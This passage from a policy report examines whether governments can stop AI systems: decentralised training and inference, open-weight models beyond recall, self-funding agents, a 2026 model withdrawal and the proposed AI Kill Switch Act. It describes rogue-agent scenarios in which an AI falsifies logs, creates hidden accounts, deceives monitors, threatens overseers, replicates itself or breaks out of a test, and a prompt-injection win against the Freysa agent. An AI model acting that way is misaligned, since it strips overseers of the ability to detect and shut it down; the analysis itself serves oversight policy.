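The figure also depends on methods that Anthropic hasn't published in full. A network that gathered 10^26 FLOP today would probably produce a worse model than Claude. This protection lasts only while the methods stay secret, and other developers may discover them independently.

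Developers could instead limit what a model can do, however little compute was used to train it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. They would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which gives models many of their practical skills. A limit on loss would in principle apply to a model trained anywhere, but it relies on developers to measure the loss and stop, and a decentralised network may have nobody who can promise to do that.

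### Reinforcement learning over scattered machines

Reinforcement learning suits decentralised networks better than the earlier stages of training do. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as one in mathematics, and a program scores them automatically. Training then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the work is producing the attempts, and the machines doing this don't need to exchange updates with one another. They download new weights from time to time and send back text, which takes up very little space. The weights can be slightly out of date, and Epoch AI notes that developers often let the machines use a version two to five training steps old.

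Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralised run of its kind. More than 800 nodes helped improve QwQ-32B, an existing model. The machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those adjusting the weights, so about 80% of the work could be done almost anywhere.

Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally. Erdil told Transformer that researchers understood this kind of training less well than ordinary training and that its effect on decentralisation was very uncertain.

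INTELLECT-2 also began with weights that somebody else had trained. A network can do this whenever a company publishes the weights of a strong model, and so skip the most demanding part of the work. A government that stopped every large training run would therefore not prevent networks from improving existing open-weight models. The networks would still need machines that could run the model fast enough to produce millions of attempts.

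## Whether models can be kept running without large data centres

Machines that can run a finished model are much easier to find than machines that can train one. During training, copies of the model have to keep exchanging updates, and each update for Covenant-72B was 144 gigabytes before compression. Copies that only answer questions don't have to exchange anything, so one in Manila keeps working if another in Oslo breaks down. Each copy needs only enough memory to hold the weights and a processor fast enough to use them.

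In *The Chip, Not the Code*, Gretzinger concludes that governments can restrict the training of new frontier models, but that decentralisation "genuinely defeats the ability to switch off access" to models whose weights are already public. How far this is true depends on the model's size and how many people want to use it.

### What it takes to hold a model

The memory a model needs follows from the number of weights and the precision with which the computer stores them:

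gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Developers often store weights at 16 bits each. People who run models on their own machines usually round them to four bits, which makes the answers slightly worse but cuts the memory to a quarter. At four bits, 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes and a trillion take up 500.

Real files are somewhat larger, because they also contain the scaling factors used in rounding and often keep the most sensitive weights at higher precision. Popular AI's buying guide *M6 Mac mini vs M5 Pro vs M5 Max vs M5 Ultra* (2026) lists two four-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, at 16 and 19 gigabytes, while the formula gives 13.5. The model also needs working memory for the conversation, about 1 gigabyte for 16,000 tokens and 16 gigabytes for the longest text it can handle.

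Desktop computers can now hold large models. In August, Apple (2026) announced a Mac Studio with up to 512 gigabytes of memory, and owners can link several by cable to hold a model too big for one.

| Weights | Memory at four bits | Hardware that can hold them in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 16 to 19 GB in practice | A Mac mini with 32 GB |
| 70 billion | 35 GB, plus overhead | A Mac mini with 64 GB |
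| 1 trillion | 500 GB, plus overhead | Two linked Mac Studios with 512 GB each |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB, plus overhead | Four linked Mac Studios with 512 GB each |

Holding a model is no use if it takes all day to answer. To write one token, the machine has to read from memory every weight that the token requires, and this reading usually limits its speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the weights read for each token.

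The 64-gigabyte Mac mini reads 307 gigabytes per second, so it could run a 70-billion-weight model at no more than about nine tokens per second, roughly as fast as a person reads. The fastest Mac Studio could reach about 34. Many of the largest models are easier to run than their size suggests because they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights but uses about 104 billion per token.

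Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports that four linked Mac Studios ran Muse Spark Open, a model with nearly a trillion weights, at more than 36 tokens per second. One person with one electrical socket can therefore run a model of that size at a comfortable speed. The machines sat side by side and shared a fast cable, so the result is little evidence of how they would perform in four different houses.

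A patient hobbyist can run even larger models. Downing (2026), in *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s*, described someone who ran Kimi K3 on a server with two consumer graphics cards, keeping most of the model in cheaper, slower memory. The server wrote 3.11 tokens per second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens took more than five minutes. Two weeks earlier, 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report, had judged it basically impossible to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's equally large successor, on a single machine with consumer graphics cards.

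### Stopping mass use and stopping the last copy

Two papers on shutdown seem to disagree about how much control over AI models is possible. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't spread its abilities on a large scale, because few people can afford the chips to serve many users. Colgan and colleagues stress how many small sites could run a model.

Both are right, because Kryś and colleagues are writing about stopping mass use of a model, while Colgan and colleagues' point matters most to someone trying to stop every copy.

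*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for other businesses, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. The hobbyist's server, running day and night, would generate about 270,000, so matching Fireworks would take roughly 150 million such servers. Four linked Mac Studios would generate about 3 million, so it would take 13 million such sets. These figures overstate the number of machines needed, since Fireworks' total presumably includes text that customers send in, which a machine can process faster than it can generate text. Even if the figures are ten times too high, no plausible group of enthusiasts could replace one large host.

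Data centres also do the work more cheaply. Each time a chip reads the weights from memory, it can use them to write the next token for many users at once, whereas a computer with one user must read all the weights for a single token. Suppose reading the weights takes 30 milliseconds, so that one user gets about 33 tokens per second. If the chip can do the arithmetic for 50 users in the same time, it produces more than 1,600 tokens per second. The lower cost gives customers a strong reason to use a large host even when the weights are free, so governments have only a few companies to send orders to.

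The list is of little help in stopping every last copy. If 20 companies handled 99% of a model's traffic and 5,000 enthusiasts handled the rest, orders to the companies would end almost all use of the model within a day. But 5,000 copies would remain, and each owner could make more.

Many systems also fall between a hobbyist's computer and the hardware of a host like Fireworks. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold a trillion weights at four bits each. It draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so its electricity use would not stand out in an office building. A small company with a few of these servers could serve hundreds of people.

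Which question matters more depends on the danger. Someone who wants to hold personal conversations with ten million voters needs a lot of computing, so shutting down the large hosts would probably stop them. But a single copy is enough for someone who wants help with one piece of malicious software, even if it runs slowly. A million-token task would take about eight hours on four Mac Studios and nearly four days on the hobbyist's server.

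About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Running that many agents at 36 tokens per second each, with one agent per set of four Mac Studios, would take 2,800 machines. A data centre could do it with far fewer chips by serving the agents together. Control over data centres would therefore limit a large attack, even by someone who already had the model's weights.

### How capable the models beyond recall are

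Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, making the model "available for independent deployment" (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). At four bits per weight, the file is about 1.4 terabytes. Anyone can download it in 31 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection and store it on a portable drive. Moonshot could remove its download page and change the licence for future users, but neither would affect copies people had already downloaded.

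The best open-weight model therefore shows roughly how capable an AI system can be and still be impossible to recall. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model had first matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

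The gap changes with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, and the gap then grew as weeks passed without a better open release. Several earlier models were two to four months behind at launch, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days in 2025. These figures don't show the gap closing steadily. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two averages of about four months, one from Epoch AI and one from Mozilla's own analysis of how long a task each model can complete.

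A single index hides large differences between skills. A Korean summary of Moonshot's announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), shows Kimi K3.1 Pro almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, scoring 65.7% against 66.4%. On ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild entire programs, it scored 31.5, against 65.0 for a commercial model. It was also far behind on a set of very hard exam questions, scoring 39.4 against 65.8.

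The gap is wider in hacking, one of the skills that worry governments most. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Developers may be widening that gap on purpose. Moonshot removed material on cybersecurity from parts of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. The model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. A developer can do this only before release. The effect was modest, and a skilled user with the weights could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

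The figures are uncertain in both directions. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the true frontier could be larger. Companies also tend to test their models at the highest effort setting, where a model may write a great deal before answering, so someone with a slow home server would either wait a very long time or accept worse results. But stealing a closed model's weights would eliminate the gap for that model.

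A gap of three to seven months between closed and open-weight models gives governments limited time to act. If a company found in January that its newest closed model had a dangerous skill, an open-weight model might have the same skill between April and August. Before then, governments could prepare defences or try to persuade developers not to publish the weights. After publication, they could restrict the large hosts but not recall the weights.

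The deadline depends on some companies continuing to publish model weights. Mozilla notes that the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it, and that a major American laboratory resumed publishing weights in the same period. A ban in one country would not bind companies in another and would leave every earlier model in circulation. Kryś and colleagues add that if companies stopped publishing, decentralised training could become a more important source of models that anyone can run. Judging by Covenant-72B, those models would be much weaker.

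### Sharing one model over the internet

People whose computers are too small to run a large model can combine their computers to run it. Petals, which researchers from the BigScience collaboration introduced in 2022, let volunteers each hold a few consecutive layers of a model on their own graphics cards. A user's computer sent each token through a chain of volunteers' computers that together held all the layers, and received a prediction of the next token. Its developers reported speeds of up to six tokens per second for Llama 2 70B, fast enough for a chat.

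Very little data passes along the chain. For Llama 2 70B, each volunteer's machine passes on 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes, which takes around a millisecond on an ordinary connection. The delay comes from the distance between machines and the number of hops. If each hop takes 50 milliseconds, a chain of three machines needs 150 milliseconds per token and cannot exceed about seven tokens per second, however fast its chips are.

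Longer chains are much slower. A four-bit copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill at least 59 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. At 50 milliseconds per hop, each token would take about three seconds, and a 1,000-token answer would take 49 minutes. Three Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes each could barely hold the same model, but would need only three hops. Home computers with a lot of memory are therefore more useful to a shared network than a large number of ordinary ones.

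A long chain can still serve many people at once, because the first machine can start on another user's token while the second works on yours. This raises the network's total output but doesn't shorten anybody's wait. Like any sharded model, the network still stops if all the holders of one part disappear.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to avoid the wait by sending the whole answer along the chain of machines once, instead of sending it one token at a time. Their model starts with random noise in place of the answer, and each machine in turn makes it a little more like real text. At 50 milliseconds per hop, three machines would spend 15 seconds passing along a 100-token answer one token at a time, but 0.15 seconds passing it along all at once, plus computation time.

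They tested this on three computers connected over the public internet, with models of up to 75.8 billion weights, and found it faster than an otherwise similar chain that produced one token at a time. But the 75.8 billion figure appears to come from a test of the serving system rather than from a useful model. The text models whose quality they measured were small, with around 12 layers, and were trained on a standard collection of Wikipedia articles. The method also needs a model trained specially for it, so a network couldn't use it to speed up Kimi K3.1 Pro.

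Other networks give each supplier a complete model to run, which avoids the chain but requires better hardware. Chutes, a service on Bittensor, pays suppliers of data-centre chips to do this. Its developers put its traffic at around 100 billion tokens a day in mid-2025, which is large for a decentralised network but 0.25% of what Fireworks was processing a year later. The developers run the website and interface that customers use to reach the suppliers, and an authority could order the developers to close them. The suppliers would still have the models but would need another way to find customers.

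Gretzinger is therefore right that people can keep an existing model available without a central server, but the networks that do so without a company as intermediary are slow, small or both. The point of control that Kryś and colleagues describe would largely disappear if a peer-to-peer network could serve millions of people at a reasonable speed. Such a network would need fast chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners are easy to identify.

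### Agents built to run without an operator

Even on a decentralised network, somebody normally wants the model to run and pays for it. A few developers have tried to remove the need for that person by building agents that hold their own money. A bank account has to belong to a person or a company, but a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a secret key, which a program can keep.

Truth Terminal, the best-known early example, had more human help than its reputation suggests. The researcher Andy Ayrey set up the chatbot on the social network X, reviewed its posts and looked after its wallet, and X could have closed its account at any time. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. It then promoted a joke cryptocurrency created by a stranger, and the currency's total value briefly passed $1 billion.

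Freysa, an AI agent that anonymous developers launched in November 2024, held a pot of money and had instructions never to give it away. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message and try to persuade it to release the money. The 482nd attempt succeeded, and the sender won about $47,000. An agent with its own funds can evidently be talked into giving them away, and would then be unable to pay for anything.

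In October 2024, Nous Research and the blockchain research group Flashbots tried to lock themselves out of their own agent's accounts. They ran the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The agent set the password for its X account and created the key to its wallet, so its makers could not post or spend on its behalf until a timer released the credentials. The server's owner could still unplug the machine.

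Sigil Wen's Automaton, from February 2026, goes further towards supporting itself. The agent pays for its server and its use of AI models from its own wallet, tries to earn more, and stops when the money runs out. Wen also designed it to start and fund copies of itself. Buterin objected that an agent that relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic was not really independent, and that putting more distance between AI systems and human feedback was a bad idea in any case. The agent's money was also vulnerable, because it paid in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, whose issuer can freeze the USDC in any wallet.

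Each of these agents needed suppliers to provide a server, a model and some way to pay or be paid, and most also needed an account on someone else's website.

| What the agent needs | Who can cut it off | Whether it could do without them |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The company that serves it | Yes, by running an open-weight model |
| A server | The owner of the machine | No, but it could move to another owner |
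| Money | The issuer of some digital currencies, or customers who stop paying | Partly, by using a currency that has no issuer |
| An account for posting or selling | The website | Partly, by using another website |

Open weights remove the first of these dependencies, but an agent that runs its own large model has to rent a whole server, whereas one that buys answers from a company pays only for the tokens it uses. If the server cost $20 an hour, the agent would have to earn $480 a day to keep running. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, but probably worse at earning money.

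The rogue agent that Colgan and colleagues imagine gets around this by creating new credentials under its operator's verified billing account. It describes the payments it extracts from victims as consulting fees. An agent with no operator would need a host willing to rent to a customer it couldn't identify. The server's owner could still turn it off, but would first have to find out what that customer was running.

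## Whether governments can in practice stop a system that one company holds

A government has its best chance of stopping an AI system when a single company runs the model and is willing to obey. Anthropic met both conditions on 12 June 2026, when it received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time to suspend foreign access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By 12:30 a.m., Kahn (2026) was reporting in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had disabled both models for everyone.

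### An order that worked within hours

The Commerce Department sent the order under US export controls, which let it require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. The controls also treat releasing the technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). The order therefore covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this included the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

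CADE points out in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) that the department had not asked for a general shutdown. Anthropic removed the models for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to consider whether they need such checks. A company with these checks could obey the same order and keep its models running for Americans.

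Even in June, the shutdown was only partial. Anthropic's other models remained available, and the company kept the weights of the two it had withdrawn. According to Anthropic, the order did not stop American employees from using those two models.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic obeyed, but objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique uncovered a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic warned that recalling every model with a similar weakness would halt new releases across the industry.

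The controls lasted 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence. Access to Fable 5 returned gradually from the next day, while the government cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was initially unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

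A letter can evidently cut off a model's users worldwide in one evening. This is weaker evidence about what would happen in an emergency, because the models were not resisting and Anthropic knew where they were running. Export controls would also work poorly against a model that was out of control, because barring foreigners from using a system doesn't stop it from running. An agent attacking hospitals from a data centre in Virginia could carry on.

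### Six ways to stop a rogue system, and how each could fail

Colgan and colleagues studied that harder case. They define loss of control as situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They exclude misuse by a person and ordinary breakdowns, because in both cases the government can still order an owner to act. They group the possible responses into six levels, from the mildest to the most drastic.

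| Rung | Action | Who has to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem | Developer, or the firm using the system | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the system and revoke its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
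| 4 | Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre operator | One missed connection keeps it online, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Cut off electricity from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI is using computers abroad |

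The June order worked on the third rung, but the first three rungs all fail in Colgan and colleagues' main scenario, where a mid-sized firm runs a licensed model on leased machines that the developer cannot control. The agent spends several weeks breaking into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while sending its owner falsified logs that show nothing wrong. It has created so many accounts that nobody has a complete list of them to revoke.

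The operator of the data centre could switch off the machines. If it refused, a court could order it to, but that would take time. The authorities could instead ask network companies to disconnect the building, but they would have to contact every company that serves it, because a building with four outside connections stays online if only three are closed. The companies might also ask which law requires them to cut off a paying customer.

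Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why a government might get as far as the sixth rung. The developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the AI may have turned the company's passwords and monitoring against it, or the people in charge may not agree in time that they have lost control. If each of these had a one in ten chance of happening and they were unrelated, all four would happen together in only one case in 10,000. But a capable AI could cause them deliberately by deceiving its monitors or threatening the people who could order a shutdown, so Colgan and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat the combination as bad luck.

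They conclude that if the US government decided tomorrow to stop such a system by cutting its power, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. This conclusion applies to a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In a crisis that threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. In a milder one, a data centre operator that wanted to help could switch off its own machines without waiting for a court. The lack of a quick legal route therefore matters most when a company refuses to help and the danger is not yet obvious enough for officials to risk breaking the law.

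Finding all the hardware a model runs on can be hard even when one company owns the model. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that AI has no single off switch, because powerful systems run across many computers. The company needs an accurate list of its servers to turn them all off, and an agent that has been falsifying the company's logs might have falsified that list too.

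### Why cutting the power may not stop the machines

Data centres have backup power so that a grid failure doesn't interrupt service to their customers, and this backup works equally well if the power is cut deliberately. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

Data centres can switch to backup power on a very large scale. ZURB's technology newsletter *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that when a power line went down outside Washington, data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts moved to backup power within about 30 seconds, twice the load that switched in a similar event in 2024.

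The computers kept running, but 404 Media reported that lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago, on a grid that serves 67 million customers. A sudden drop in demand upsets the balance between how much electricity power stations produce and how much people use. Disconnecting one building would probably have little effect on anyone else, but cutting off every large data centre in a region at once could disturb the supply to homes and hospitals without stopping the computers.

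If a site had two days of diesel for its backup generators and could not get more, cutting its grid connection would stop it after two days. Police could go in and turn off the generators sooner, but once inside, they could turn off the servers instead. Cutting the grid supply therefore helps mainly when nobody can enter the site and the authorities can wait.

Some data centres will not need the grid. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* finds that companies are increasingly turning to "behind-the-meter" power, which they generate on their own side of the electricity meter. ZURB's newsletter reports that Meta is funding at least a dozen gas plants. A utility can't disconnect a site that makes its own electricity. To shut it down, the authorities would have to go to the owner or the gas supplier.

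### What the AI Kill Switch Act would add

A bill in Congress would create some of the missing authority. Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face days earlier. The sponsors also pointed to the June order against Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

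Under the sponsors' draft of 13 July, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop running a model, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and decide that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
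- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of what it can do, intends or has done from the means of monitoring it or shutting it down;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to obey "as soon as practicable", tell its users, and keep the weights and operating records. The department would then check that it had complied, by inspection if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order and would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days.

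A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The maximum for other violations, such as failing to maintain a way to shut the model down, is $2 million a day. A company just above the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year would take in about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the $20 million fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year would take in $137 million a day. It would lose more by stopping than by paying the fine, although the damage to its reputation and a possible court order might still persuade it to comply.

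The fine also could not take effect immediately, because the company is entitled to notice and a hearing first. The Attorney General could go to court as well. If a company refuses to obey, the government would therefore mostly be back on the slow route that Colgan and colleagues describe. More broadly, they complain that current proposals address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how anyone would do it. H.R. 9917 partly fills that gap, since it would require companies to build and maintain the means of shutting down their own models. But its emergency orders would go only to AI companies, not to data centre landlords, network carriers or utilities, so the bill does not cover the last three rungs of the ladder.

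It also would not apply to every powerful model, because the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US market prices for renting computers. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, that buys 50 million hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% of peak speed. Covenant-72B took less than a hundredth of this. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so some of them could fall close to the threshold, unless the government also counted the computing used for experiments. Because the threshold is in dollars, cheaper chips would let developers train larger models without crossing it.

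The company must also operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A company with a dangerous new model and little or no revenue from it would fall outside the definition. The mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario probably would too. The developer that licensed the model to that firm might qualify, but could not carry out the order.

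The draft's only reference to open weights is that the Secretary, when updating the definitions each year, would consider how developers make their weights available. An order to a large company that had published a model would apply only to the company's own hosted service. Smaller hosts would be below the revenue threshold, and the bill exempts anyone who runs a model or offers it to others only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

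A decentralised network would escape for the more basic reason that an emergency order has to go to a "covered entity". If 1,000 independent participants shared $1 billion a year equally from a model, their total earnings would be twice the threshold, but each would earn only $1 million. Their earnings would count together only if they were affiliates, meaning that one controlled another or the same owner controlled them all. The Secretary could lower the threshold by rule, but if nobody operated an agent, there would still be no one to receive the order, inform the agent's users and confirm that it had stopped.

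Frazier and his co-author Lisa Klaassen think that lawmakers have also left it dangerously unclear when a shutdown would be justified. H.R. 9917 sets clear figures for deaths and damage, but its definition of loss of control is much looser. Companies' models often pursue goals that nobody intended, usually with minor results, so the Secretary would have a lot of discretion, and the bill requires only that the response be proportionate.

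The power is otherwise narrow. The Secretary could not issue an emergency order until an incident had occurred, even if a model's abilities were alarming. The weakness that led to the June withdrawal would probably not have qualified, because it let people misuse the model and had caused no comparable harm. Incidents during structured testing would not count either, and OpenAI's agents were in a test when they broke out, though lawyers could argue about whether the test was still under way when the agents reached Hugging Face. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is a long time in a scenario where an agent breaks into hundreds of organisations over a few weeks.

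Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, under a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that the June order did not meet that standard. H.R. 9917 would partly meet it by providing appeals and requiring a report to Congress after each order. Fair procedures conflict with the need to act fast, so the bill would make the company stop the model first and appeal afterwards. This is sensible as long as the weights survive and the company can restart the model if it wins.

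By 5 October, at least ten more members from both parties had joined the bill's sponsors, and the House had not voted on it, according to PolicyRisk (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Why Britain turned down a switch

The British government has considered similar powers and rejected them. The UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), an amendment by the MP Alex Sobel to a cyber security bill, covers emergencies in which an AI system used by a data centre causes or contributes to the compromise of other computer systems. The minister would need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that this was happening, whereas H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to decide that an incident has occurred.

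In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called them a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure. Unlike H.R. 9917, both proposals would let ministers act against data centres as well as AI companies.

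On 11 September 2026, the Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). That is true of AI as a whole, since an agent in Virginia could attack a British hospital even if every data centre in Britain had closed. But it is a weaker reason to refuse the narrower power in the amendments, because ministers could physically shut down a British data centre that was hosting a rogue agent.

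The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a different reason in December, when asked about a British AI law more generally. He told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). His argument is about bargaining power, because a foreign company that dislikes a British rule can withhold its model, and Britain may lose more than the company does.

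The government has not ruled out every kind of control. A week before it rejected the kill switch, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to Howse (2026) in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. Such restrictions would protect against some kinds of misuse without stopping the model. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's preferred approach, an international agreement on the principle that humans must always retain control over AI. An agreement that included the United States could reach the companies that Britain can't. For now, Britain has no law written specifically for AI, according to the House of Lords Library.

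### The cost of stopping a service people rely on

Reynolds's worry about losing access is one form of a more general problem, which is that turning off an AI system does more harm as the system becomes more useful. A hospital that uses a model to read scans would have to find doctors to do the work. A company that depends on a model for customer service might have to stop taking orders. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about H.R. 9917 on behalf of businesses that have built their operations around frontier models.

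A rough calculation shows how much dependence could change an official's decision. Suppose a suspect system might cause $100 billion of damage, and that experts need five days with the system switched off to find out whether it is dangerous. If the shutdown costs the economy $1 billion a day, it is worth ordering whenever the chance of disaster is above

5 × $1 billion ÷ $100 billion = 5%.

If people come to rely on the system so heavily that each day without it costs $10 billion, the risk has to be above 50% to justify stopping it. An official who saw a 20% risk would have stopped the system in the first case but not in this one.

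Backups lower this threshold again. If hospitals and companies could do 80% of the work with an older model, the $10 billion daily cost would fall to $2 billion and the threshold to 10%. Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary should consider requiring a move to a backup or an earlier version, and should also consider the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Backups help only if they don't share the fault, and customers have to test them before an emergency.

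The June withdrawal probably caused little disruption by comparison. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were new, so few organisations can have depended on them, and customers could return to Anthropic's older models. An order to switch off all of a company's models after several years of use would be a much harder test. Such an order might also be less popular than polls suggest. Frazier and Klaassen cite one in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused, but a pause in development would not take away a service they already used.

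The government that orders a shutdown may also not bear the consequences. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that the June order cut Britain off from the models without warning. American officials had little reason to consider the effect on British users. In the UK Parliament, an MP asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, how Britain could reduce its dependence after the United States had delayed its access to advanced models. Narayan replied that a country also has to be able to get essential supplies such as Nvidia's chips, without which it can't run AI.

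ITPro quotes Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, as saying that Britain has handed foreign governments and companies "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. He wants the government to buy British, which would benefit his company. The article also cites a survey by Proton, another technology company with an interest in the subject, in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Their concern is reasonable after what happened in June. But if countries respond by building their own models and data centres, the United States will be able to stop a smaller share of the world's AI, and a worldwide halt will need the agreement of more governments.

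Customers' dependence on a system could also make the company less willing to stop it. The company would lose income, might face lawsuits from customers, and could truthfully tell the government that hospitals would suffer. Colgan and colleagues list commercial and legal concerns among the reasons a developer might refuse. A government that uses the same model for its own work would have another reason to hesitate.

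When one company holds a system, a government has someone to send an order to and, usually, a building to go to. But it may lack the legal authority to act, be unable to act quickly enough, or not want to. Before an emergency, governments can reduce these problems by passing a law that covers landlords and network companies, keeping a register of where the largest models run, and making hospitals practise working without those models. These measures wouldn't create an operator for a network that doesn't have one.

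## What happened when authorities tried to shut down other decentralised networks

Governments and courts have tried to stop networks with no single operator since about 2000. They closed the music service Napster, but BitTorrent, which replaced much of it, still works. China's ban on Bitcoin mining led miners to move most of their machines abroad or hide them. Police broke up a network of hijacked computers, and US sanctions reduced the use of a program that nobody could switch off.

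### File sharing with and without an index

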